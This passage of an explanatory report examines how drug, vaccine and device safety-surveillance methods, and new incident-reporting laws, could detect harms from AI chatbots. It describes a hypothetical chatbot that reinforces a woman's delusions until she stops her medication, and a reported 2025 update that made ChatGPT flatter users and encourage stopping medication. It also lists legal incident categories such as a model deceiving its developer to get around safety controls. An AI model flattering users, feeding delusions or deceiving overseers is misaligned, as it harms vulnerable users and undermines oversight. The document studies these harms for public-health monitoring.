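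The methods guide *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore rules out using the ratios to claim causation, calculate incidence or rank products by risk. It allows incidence calculations only where investigators have good data on background rates or on use. Researchers often ignore such advice. The guide cites a review of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which overstated the causal link or gave clinical recommendations.

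Publicity can create a signal even when a drug's risk has not changed. Suppose only 2 of the new drug's 200 reports mentioned liver failure, about the same share as for other drugs. A news story then prompts 18 more patients to report liver failures that would otherwise have gone unreported. The PRR rises from about 1 to about 9. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in children and teenagers, adds that people may report conspicuous events such as suicidal behaviour more readily than less noticeable ones. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists two related distortions. Attention to one drug can raise the number of reports on similar drugs, and reports tend to surge just after launch and then decline.

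Lawsuits have a similar effect, and it can be large. A study of 3.3 million FDA reports from 2003 to 2011, described in the trade magazine MedEsthetics, found that attorneys had filed almost 90% of the reports linking the acne drug isotretinoin to inflammatory bowel disease, but only 3.6% of drug reports overall. In the liver example, removing 90% of the 20 cases would cut the PRR from 9.8 to about 1.1. An attorney's report may well describe a real illness, but attorneys gather reports of the illness they are suing over and leave out the same drug's headaches and rashes. *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Gupta, Ray and colleagues, 2025) later reached the conclusion in its title by studying a cohort of patients instead of reports.

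A product with many reports of an event can also hide a signal for another product. Suppose an older drug, known to damage the liver, adds 1,000 reports of liver failure to the "all other drugs" row. Liver failure then makes up 10% of the reports in that row, the same share as for the new drug, and the new drug's PRR falls from 9.8 to 1.0. Investigators who notice the problem can correct for it by leaving the older drug out or by comparing the new drug only with others for the same disease, as the resmetirom study did.

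### Testing the same data every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink links vaccinations to later diagnoses for more than 9 million members of American health plans. Because it records who had which vaccine and when, investigators can calculate μ, the number of events expected among vaccinated people if the vaccine were harmless, and compare it with n, the number that occurred. Events that occur independently at a steady rate follow a Poisson distribution, so the test uses that distribution to calculate how much more probable n is under a raised risk than under the normal risk.

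If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, the expected number becomes Rμ. The value of R that makes n most probable is n/μ, and putting it into the Poisson formula gives the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = n ln(n/μ) − (n − μ), when n exceeds μ

The score is zero when n is at or below μ. Investigators recalculate it at every update and raise an alarm if it crosses a threshold set in advance.

An earlier form of the test required choosing R beforehand, and tests with different values of R could contradict each other. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, explains that if a vaccine raised risk by 20%, a test set to look for a 20% increase could signal a problem while a test set to look for a doubling indicated none. The current version, MaxSPRT, avoids this by estimating R from the data.

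The threshold has to be higher for repeated tests than for a single test. A harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in one test at the 5% level, and about a 40% chance of raising at least one in ten tests on ten separate groups. Weekly tests reuse the earlier data, so the chance grows more slowly, but with enough tests a false alarm becomes almost certain. For a single test at the 5% level, the LLR needs to reach only about 1.35. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives the thresholds that keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over the whole period of surveillance. They rise from 2.85 if surveillance stops once μ reaches 1 to 4.32 if it continues until μ reaches 1,000.

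Kulldorff and Silva also found that detection improves if no alarm is allowed until several events have occurred. With a standard threshold, a single event can trigger an alarm if it comes early enough. Requiring at least six events before an alarm allows a lower threshold later. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, monitored until μ reaches 20, this raises the chance of detection from 92% to 95%, and the alarm comes slightly earlier on average. If the vaccine raises the risk by only 50%, the same monitoring detects the increase just over half the time.

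### A vaccine alarm after one year

MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, went on sale in the United States after its approval in 2005. The Datalink's weekly monitoring covered doses given from early 2006. According to Pediatric News (2008), the alarm came in the week of 11 February 2007. After 25,779 doses, there had been 59 seizures within 42 days of vaccination, against an expected 38:

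59 × ln(59/38) − (59 − 38) = 5.0

With 38 seizures expected, a single test would have produced a signal at 49. Continuous monitoring planned to run until μ reached 100 would have required 57.

The investigators took another year to bring the finding to the national vaccine committee, which then dropped its preference for the combined vaccine. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein and colleagues, 2010) reports that reviewers checked 451 medical charts and confirmed that 94% of the coded events were acute seizures. The extra seizures occurred between 7 and 10 days after vaccination, when the risk was 1.98 times as high as when the measles-mumps-rubella and chickenpox vaccines were given separately. That amounts to one additional seizure per 2,300 doses. A study sponsored by the manufacturer, summarised in slides from the CDC, the US public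 health agency, found a risk ratio of 2.2, though with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 4.7.

A paediatrician would have to give thousands of doses to see one extra seizure, and seizures also follow the separate vaccines, so spontaneous reports would probably never have settled the question. Weekly monitoring can also ease concern about a suspected harm. Davis recounts that doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine, but the Datalink showed no increase and vaccination continued.

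Investigators have since applied the method more widely. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial using data from about eight million insurance members. MaxSPRT detected four of five known drug harms and raised no alarm for two control drugs. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026) applied MaxSPRT monthly to COVID-19 vaccines.

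Its weak point is the expected number. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the Poisson version treats the background rate as known without error. If the true rate is 10% higher than the investigators assumed, a harmless product will drift towards an alarm as data accumulate, and on average its score will pass 4.32 by the time μ reaches about 900. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats such error as a separate problem that needs its own correction. Klein and colleagues dealt with it by repeating their analysis on recent years only, and by comparing the days of highest risk with other days after vaccination.

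### DELTA and the closure device

Device registries provide a comparison group from the same period, so analysts can worry much less about outdated background rates. The DELTA (Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis) program monitors such registries automatically. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) reports its best-known test, which checked the safety of Mynx, a device that seals the hole in the leg artery after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Mynx was already under some suspicion.

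*Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification* (Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, 2020) describes how DELTA compares the Mynx with other closure devices. DELTA uses 15 facts about each patient, such as age, diabetes and the urgency of the procedure, to estimate the probability that the patient would receive a Mynx. It then pairs each Mynx patient with a patient who had nearly the same probability but received a different closure device within six months. It repeats the matching every quarter and compares the two groups' complication rates. It raises an alert if the confidence interval for the difference, which is widened to account for the repeated comparisons, excludes zero.

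Among 73,124 Mynx patients, 1.2% had a vascular complication such as bleeding at the puncture site, compared with 0.8% of the matched patients. The first alerts came within 12 months of monitoring, and Resnic and colleagues confirmed them in 48,992 later patients. A hospital that used 500 of the devices would see about six complications instead of four, a difference too small for doctors to notice and report. The 15 facts used for matching don't include the doctor's experience, so differences in experience could distort the comparison, just as the choice of surgeon could for the Stanford hips.

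Majithia and colleagues reran the surveillance with data from 18 months earlier, and the alert came 12 months sooner. Doctors implanted 24,949 Mynx devices during those 12 months. Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the first alert could have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. That seems too high, because patients would presumably have received another device with a complication rate of 0.73%, and over the whole study the 109,857 Mynx patients had only about 520 more complications than the patients matched to them.

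DELTA can also raise false alerts. *Automated surveillance to detect postprocedure safety signals of approved cardiovascular devices* (Resnic, Gross and colleagues, 2010) reports 21 analyses of seven devices in Massachusetts, three of which produced lasting alerts. Further checks supported the two alerts for a heart stent but not the one for a closure device, and one false alarm is unsurprising across 21 analyses.

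Other comparisons have found no problem. ACC's *No Differences in Lead Failure in Most Common ICD Leads* (2020) describes a registry study that found no clinically significant difference among the four most common models of the wires that connect implanted defibrillators to the heart. Drozda, Ssemaganda and colleagues, in *Testing a Cloud-Based Model for Active Surveillance of Medical Devices*, ran DELTA on hospital records instead of a national registry, using device identifiers to tell which of two stents each patient had. They found no significant difference in deaths or major cardiac events after a year, in line with randomised trials. However, *Medical Devices and Real-World Data* (Alcalde-Herraiz and Prieto-Alhambra, 2026) discusses a review that found European registries inconsistent with each other and often incomplete.

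### What reporting ratios would need for AI

Investigators need a stable list of products for the rows of a two-by-two table. Drug reports name a medicine whose composition stays the same. A row labelled with a chatbot's name would combine every version that has carried the name and miss apps that run the same model under another brand.

Analysts need an agreed list of harms for the table's columns. Drug regulators use MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges medical terms in a hierarchy. A coder can enter the same standard term whether a patient writes "threw up" or a doctor writes "emesis". Analysts can then count that term alone or with other stomach and bowel complaints. The dictionary exists in many languages, so reports from different countries can go into one table.

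AI has no standard vocabulary for harms equivalent to MedDRA. MedDRA can describe a suicide attempt or a delusion that follows conversations with a chatbot, but it was not designed to describe a false accusation, a wrongly refused loan or a student's growing reliance on AI for company. The standard vocabulary that Balendran and colleagues propose mostly describes data and models, such as training details and evaluation metrics, but a table of harms also needs standard names for the harms.

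Inconsistent names can hide a real signal or create a false one. If reporters scatter the 20 liver failures evenly over ten labels, and do the same for other drugs, each label has only two reports for this drug, below the usual minimum of three. If the labels differ by product, the ratios become misleading. For example, if users of a companion app call their problem "dependence" and users of a general assistant call the same problem "overuse", each product will appear to have a harm of its own.

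The table also needs ordinary complaints as a baseline for the suspicious ones. AI incident databases that rely on news reports contain few of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that these databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse ones. If 90% of the "anything else" reports in the liver example were missing from both rows, the ROR would stay at 10.8 but the PRR would drop to 5.6. If they were missing mainly for little-known products, because journalists cover minor faults only in famous ones, both ratios would be wrong. One very famous chatbot could also mask signals about the others, as the older liver drug did.

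Counting incidents over time, without any ratio, has its own problem. That paper and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) both separate three things that a raw count combines:

recorded cases = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use doubles and the share of harms recorded also doubles, the count quadruples with no change in risk. The classification framework estimates trends in harm and in use separately, and its case study of chatbots and self-harm found that imperfect public data can support a meaningful analysis. The public health paper proposes that experts, aided by statistical models, declare which phase a type of incident is in, much as health agencies do with epidemics. Both approaches could help show whether a type of harm is becoming more common, but they don't replace a comparison between products.

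### Who is left to compare with?

Sequential testing would need a count of an AI system's users, to calculate μ, and records linking those users to what happened to them. Even with both, choosing a comparison group would be difficult. People who avoid AI are becoming rare, and they probably differ from users in age, work and health. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, in which case users would have more crises than non-users even if the chatbot helped them.

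Comparing one AI product with another, as Resnic and colleagues compared Mynx with other closure devices, avoids some of these problems. But such a comparison can find only differences between products. If every chatbot doubled the risk of some harm, the comparison would not detect the increase.

Klein and colleagues also compared vaccinated children with themselves at other times, which controls for anything about a child that stays the same. This works well when a single injection is followed by a few days of raised risk, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening has no separate periods of raised and normal risk to compare.

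### Before and after an update

Before-and-after comparisons are easier for AI systems than for drugs. A provider can replace the model behind a product for all its users on a single date, whereas patients start a new drug at different times and for different reasons. Investigators can compare the rate of harm in the weeks before the change with the rate in the weeks after. Most users are the same people in both periods, and they didn't choose the update, so differences between people who prefer different products affect the comparison much less.

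In principle, investigators can count events across a whole region, such as emergency visits for self-harm, without knowing who the users are. But including non-users dilutes any change in users' risk. Suppose an update doubles users' risk of some event, and users and non-users had equal risk before. The table shows roughly how many events the "before" period must contain for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, if the periods before and after the update are equally long.

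| Share of people in the records who use the product | Rise in total events | Events needed before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 80 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,650 |
| 1% | 1% | 158,000 |

The design looks feasible for a product used by half the population, but for one used by 1%, it would require an enormous set of records, and almost any other change could produce a rise as small as 1%.

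Many other things can change around the date of an update. The provider may add features or cut the price, and the launch may bring in new users and publicity, which raises reporting even if harm stays constant. School terms and holidays affect mental health visits. A rival may release a model in the same week. If the provider releases the update in stages, there is no single date, but users still waiting for it make a useful comparison group.

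Changes in record-keeping can be mistaken for changes in harm. When Davis and colleagues tested their monitoring on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what trials had shown. The health plans had probably become better at collecting data over time, so they recorded more seizures after the switch. The expected result appeared only after the team adjusted for this trend. A clinic that started asking patients about chatbots in the month of an update would likewise make the update look more harmful than it was.

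The standard remedy is to look for the same change where the update can't have caused it. If events rise by 15% among users of the updated product and by 10% among users of a product that did not change, the update accounts for a rise of at most about 4.5%, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Business customers who stay on the old version could serve as the unchanged group. Investigators can also check an outcome that the update should not affect, such as broken wrists. If the update caused the rise in harm, the rate should fall again after the provider withdraws the update.

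Nobody seems to have published such a study of harms around a real AI update. The nearest work concerns accuracy. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing whether a clinical model's performance M has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ between two dates:

H₀: M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ

They designed this mainly for a model that stays the same while its patients or hospital change, and left out language models. They also stress that the correct answers needed to measure performance often arrive late or never. According to a review they cite, only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have any plan for surveillance after deployment.

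The design also suits sudden harms much better than slow ones. If an update makes a chatbot more likely to give dangerous advice about medicines, poisonings could rise within days. If it makes users gradually more isolated, the effect may take months to appear in clinic records, and by then the provider may have replaced the model several times. Monitoring every update for many harms also brings back the problem of repeated looks. Checking twenty updates for ten harms each takes 200 tests, and at the 5% level about ten would raise an alarm even if no update had any effect.

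## What official reporting systems capture about AI

The methods described so far are easiest to try on medical devices that contain AI, because each has a product name, an entry in the FDA's records and a manufacturer with the usual duty to report. Chatbot providers also have duties to report harm, but these are newer and much narrower. AI devices therefore give some idea of how well reporting can work for AI when the legal requirements are already in place.

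### 943 reports on AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. Their data cover 823 devices and 943 reports. Of these reports, 857 (91%) carry the label "malfunction", 84 "injury" and two "death". Malfunctions make up 77% of reports on devices without AI.

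The reports fall under only 20 of the FDA's product codes, three-letter labels that each stand for a type of device.

| Type of device | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mass spectrometer that identifies microbes | 319 | 34% |
| Home glucose meter with a phone app | 275 | 29% |
| Software that models blood flow in the heart's arteries | 101 | 11% |
| Blood cell counters | 81 | 9% |
| Radiotherapy planning software | 48 | 5% |
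| The other 15 codes | 119 | 13% |

Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in their own table the top four codes hold 82% of the reports and the top five hold 87%. Since one code can cover several devices, the four most-reported devices account for at most 82%. The paper compares the 98% with about 85% for devices without AI and concludes that reports on AI devices are unusually concentrated. The corrected figure of at most 82% does not support that conclusion.

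Most AI devices have no reports. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 691 devices and found 489 reports, all on 36 devices. The other 655 may be safe, or little used, or wrong in ways nobody noticed, and there is no way to tell without knowing how much each device was used. A large number of reports is just as ambiguous, because some manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting.

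Reports on AI devices also leave more fields empty than device reports in general:

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(For the second row, the paper's text gives 73%, but its own counts, 610 of 943 reports, come to 65%.)

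These gaps may have little to do with AI. Two products account for 63% of the reports, so the table could largely reflect how two companies fill in the form. One sells its glucose meter directly to consumers, who can be hard to follow up with. In one report the company wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot the problem, and in another that it had received no reply to repeated messages.

### What the reports describe

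Few of the narratives contain much information about an algorithm. Most reports on the mass spectrometer describe a misidentified microbe, and many of these errors seem to come from gaps in the device's library of known microbes. Such an error could be life-threatening or trivial, and it is rarely clear from the reports which it was. Many of the glucose meter reports describe user error, such as using expired test strips.

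The only two deaths in the data both involve the glucose meter, and in both cases the customer's spouse contacted the company. One spouse said the death had nothing to do with the meter, and the other gave no indication that it did. The company filed both reports as deaths anyway. Lalani and colleagues found the opposite error, with many deaths filed under other labels.

Babic and colleagues also object to the label "injury" on a case from January 2019. The blood-flow software had given a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, a scan showed that the result was a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues think the label is wrong because the device did not cause the harm.

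That seems too strict. Under the FDA rules that Babic and colleagues describe, user error can make an event reportable. The hospital also received a single result, and an error in it affected the patient the same way whether the software or the analyst made it. Leaving out human mistakes would hide a common cause of harm. Babic and colleagues also cite earlier research on MAUDE, which found that the way people use AI devices is especially likely to cause harm.

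A small number of reports can also describe a serious problem. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely has only two reports, both of a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was severely harmed either time.

### Errors that no single patient reveals

Even complete and accurate reports would miss some of the most important failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that estimates each patient's chance of having a disease. It gives 100 patients an estimate of 80%, but only 30 of them are ill.

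The tool is badly wrong, but no individual case shows it. For the 30 patients who are ill, 80% was a reasonable warning. The tool gave each of the 70 healthy patients a 20% chance of being healthy, so any one of them could be an expected exception. The error is visible only in the total, because about 20 patients should be healthy and 70 are. If the estimates were right, the chance of seeing that many healthy patients would be far below one in a trillion.

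Smaller errors take more patients to detect. Suppose the tool gives 80% when the true figure is 70%. An investigator would need about 140 patients with confirmed diagnoses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the error affects only a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the total rises to about 1,400. A doctor who uses the tool twice a week would need 13 years to see that many. A form for reporting one event also has no natural place to describe a pattern across 1,400 people.

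Such errors can appear after approval even if nobody changes the software. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changes, for instance when a hospital uses a tool tested on general admissions to manage the queue for intensive care. In covariate shift, only the mix of patients changes, as when a tool developed on obese younger men is used for older men who are not obese. An algorithm can also be unstable, giving very different answers for two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way, which somebody can notice only by comparing the two.

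Some failures produce no event. If a triage tool is useless, doctors may ignore it, and few would think to report it.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to the training data and conditions of use, along with checks for instability and for differences between patient groups. These updates would fill a gap, but they would depend on what the manufacturer knows. As Babic and colleagues acknowledge, the mix of patients can change without the manufacturer noticing. The manufacturer may also never learn the final diagnoses, which it would need for the calculation above. Hospitals are better placed to do that calculation because they can keep the tool's estimates and the diagnoses together.

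### Recalls with no report beforehand

Recalls provide a rough test of the databases, because a recall means somebody found a fault worth correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. They searched MAUDE and a collection of field safety notices, which manufacturers use to announce corrective action, from 18 European countries.

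| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source, and 29 (67%) had no report in MAUDE. Lin and colleagues matched devices to reports differently and found no report for 26 of 40 recalled devices (65%).

The figures suggest that most faults in AI devices are found by means other than MAUDE reports. A recall without a report does not necessarily mean that surveillance failed, because the manufacturer may have found the fault through its own testing before it harmed anyone.

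Many of the faults also had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a short battery life, a broken locking mechanism and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, as well as for software that flipped images or displayed another patient's scan. Ren and colleagues estimate that devices combining hardware and software had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 1.92 to 10.66.

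They also emphasise usage problems, in which people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a problem on record. After adjustment for other factors, the recall rate was 3.33 times as high as for other devices (interval 0.97 to 10.71), so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a tenfold increase. The analysis treats a usage problem as a fixed property of the device, whether it came to light before or after the recall. Because a recall can itself prompt people to report problems, this result can't show that usage reports give early warning.

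Reports from other countries are harder to study. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) planned a review covering the United States, Britain and Australia, and found no reporting process designed for AI devices. Researchers can search Australia's database for "software" but not for AI, so they must sort the results by hand. Britain publishes safety notices instead of the reports themselves.

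### Who must report harm from a chatbot?

Device rules don't normally cover a general-purpose chatbot, because its provider does not sell it as a medical device. Several newer laws require some AI developers to report incidents. An invented case illustrates what these laws cover. A woman with a history of psychosis talks to a chatbot most evenings for five months. The chatbot agrees with her growing belief that her neighbours are sending her signals. She stops taking her medication, her delusions get worse, and her sister takes her to hospital, where she spends three weeks on a psychiatric ward.

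| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does it cover this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most powerful models, since August 2025 | 15 days under the code of practice, 10 for a death | Probably, if the provider learns of it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, from December 2027 for most stand-alone systems | 15 days, 10 for a death | Not for an ordinary chatbot |
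| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

The EU AI Act has the broadest definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The woman's three weeks in hospital would very likely count as serious harm to health.

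One set of reporting duties covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the woman's case, because an ordinary chatbot is not on the high-risk list.

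The other set applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model poses if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

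A voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The code expressly includes mental health, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report.

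The rules would formally require the provider to report the woman's case, but the deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, which may never happen. The provider may hold five months of conversations but has no way of knowing that she is in hospital, and the hospital has no duty under these rules to tell it. The code suggests that providers look for incidents in places such as news stories, police reports and social media, where an ordinary psychiatric admission will rarely appear. If she used a companion app built on another company's model, the app's maker would also have to pass the information on.

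California's SB 53 covers far fewer events. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

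A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

The woman's case fits none of these four kinds of incident, and it wouldn't fit even if she had died. A thousand similar cases wouldn't fit either, because they are separate incidents and involve no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control. Members of the public can report to the same office, but the law provides that channel for the same four kinds of incident.

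According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on January 1, 2027, at the same time as a similar Illinois law. As amended in 2026, the New York law covers much the same incidents as California's, so its shorter deadline doesn't help with harms that fall outside them.

Another California law, SB 243, comes somewhat closer. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The count will relate to suicidal thoughts but not delusions, and it won't include what happened to users after a referral.

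*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the monitoring of general-purpose AI after release as still largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. One open problem it lists is how to link data on use to data on real-world harm. In the woman's case, that would mean linking her conversations to her hospital admission.

### Mandatory reports for a few events, voluntary reports for the rest

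*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a broader reporting system for AI, based on a survey of 11 existing systems in health, transport and digital safety. AI developers would have to report severe events on a short list, and users and businesses could voluntarily report other harms. The list would start short because vague or broad criteria overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. The agency would extend the list as it learned more.

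*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) made much the same recommendation to the state's governor in June 2025. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which includes a short list of harms to report but no voluntary channel for reporting others.

That omission matters because both proposals present reporting as a way to discover unexpected harms. A list of reportable events can include only harms that someone anticipated, so the unexpected ones have to be found through voluntary reports. Without those, a state can receive every report the law requires and still learn nothing about delusions.

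Mandatory reporting works best when an event is hard to miss. Gailmard and colleagues cite a federal rule that required developers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within a day. Everyone involved in a crash knows that it happened, when, and to which car. A delusion that worsens over five months has no single moment that clearly calls for a report. The developer has the duty to report and can see the conversations, but not the diagnosis. The psychiatrist who knows the diagnosis usually can't see the conversations and would be reporting voluntarily. The record of voluntary reporting for drugs and devices suggests that most psychiatrists would not report.

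To encourage honest reports, Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent. The proposal is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots who report a safety problem get some protection from penalties such as licence suspension.

This might not work as well for chatbots. Bommasani and colleagues note that reporting systems may work better for risks that everyone involved wants to reduce. A pilot has reason to report a confusing runway sign because he or she may have to land there again. A chatbot company does not share its users' risk of psychosis, and a report could be used against it in a lawsuit. Protecting the company from civil claims would remove that deterrent to reporting, but it could also leave an injured user without compensation.

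Someone also has to review the reports. Gailmard and colleagues propose sending them to existing agencies where possible, so reports on AI in medical devices would go to the FDA. No agency has an equivalent role for general-purpose chatbots, though a central AI office could pass reports on. Reviewing reports can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

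Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their system would still need a denominator from another source, and that people can report only what they recognise as an adverse event.

### Pooling reports from users and their families

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose schemes in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it, and an administrator would analyse the reports together over time. A pattern in the reports would trigger action, even if no single report would. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Unlike databases of AI incidents in the news, each scheme would cover one system, so the reports could together show in detail how it behaves.

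Dai and colleagues use two episodes involving ChatGPT in spring 2025 to show why they think a reporting system for AI is needed. In one, a late-April update made the chatbot excessively flattering. Users posted examples, some of which showed it encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that social media worked as a crude reporting system because the problem affected many people at once and made for entertaining posts.

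Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them and withdrawing it could not fully solve the problem. National magazines covered the stories as individual cases, which Dai and colleagues consider weaker evidence of a general problem than a pattern across many reports.

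Their scheme fits the case of the woman on the psychiatric ward better than any of the laws do. A report could describe months of conversations instead of one bad answer. Relatives could also submit it, which matters because someone with a delusion is unlikely to report it as one. One of their sample reports is about a partner whom the chatbot keeps calling a "chosen one".

Analysing the reports is harder than collecting them, because some people are more willing to report than others. In related work on bank loans, Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on how much that willingness can vary. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's applicants but 30% of those who report unfair treatment. If everyone is equally likely to report a problem, the group's rate of problems is

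(30/10) / (70/90) = 3.9

times that of other applicants. If members of the group might be up to twice as likely to report, the true ratio could be as low as 1.9, which is still a sign of unfairness. If they might be four times as likely, the reports prove nothing. Their method repeats the test as reports arrive and limits the overall chance of a false alarm, as MaxSPRT does for vaccines. It doesn't need to know what share of problems people report, but it does need to know who the applicants are.

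The same group of researchers studied comments that a hospital system had collected from clinicians about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. They grouped the comments by content and found types of error that could affect patients' safety. The clinicians were well placed to notice errors because they could check the tool's notes against an appointment they had just held, whereas a chatbot user has nothing similar to check against.

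Rare harms would also produce few reports. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and it seriously worsens delusions in 100 of them in a year. If relatives reported 6% of these cases, the median for drug reactions in Hazell and Shakir's review, the administrator would receive six reports. Software that groups similar texts might well pick them out from thousands of complaints about bugs and tone. But some people with psychosis would get worse each year even without a chatbot, and a few of their relatives would send in similar reports, so six reports would be a signal at most.

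Analysing reports together can reveal patterns that individual cases do not. When doctors began to notice heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, the discussion was at first about vaccinated people in general. Later analysis, including of reports to the national vaccine database, showed that the raised risk was mainly in younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank for a response. Academics have found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted.

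They discuss objections to their own proposal. People may not know they can report, or may not bother. Others may flood the system with false reports, as organised groups already do with online reviews. A company that runs its own scheme can keep the findings to itself, while an outside body may run out of money. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used volunteers' reports to show that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

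Deciding who runs the scheme is probably the hardest problem. Statistical methods can allow for some uneven reporting, and the administrator can check a sample of reports. But only the provider can match a report to the conversations and model version behind it, and the provider has the most to lose from what it finds. An outside administrator would need access to that data, which the proposal does not guarantee. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, and they argue that the way to settle the objections is to build some and see how they work.

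## Searching clinical notes for harm from chatbots

The psychiatrist who treats the woman with delusions about her neighbours will probably never report her chatbot, but will write notes throughout her three weeks on the ward. If a note mentions the chatbot, a search of the hospital's records can find that note. Research groups in Denmark and Tennessee have searched the records of large psychiatric services in this way, and a third study is under way in London.

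### 181 notes out of 10.7 million

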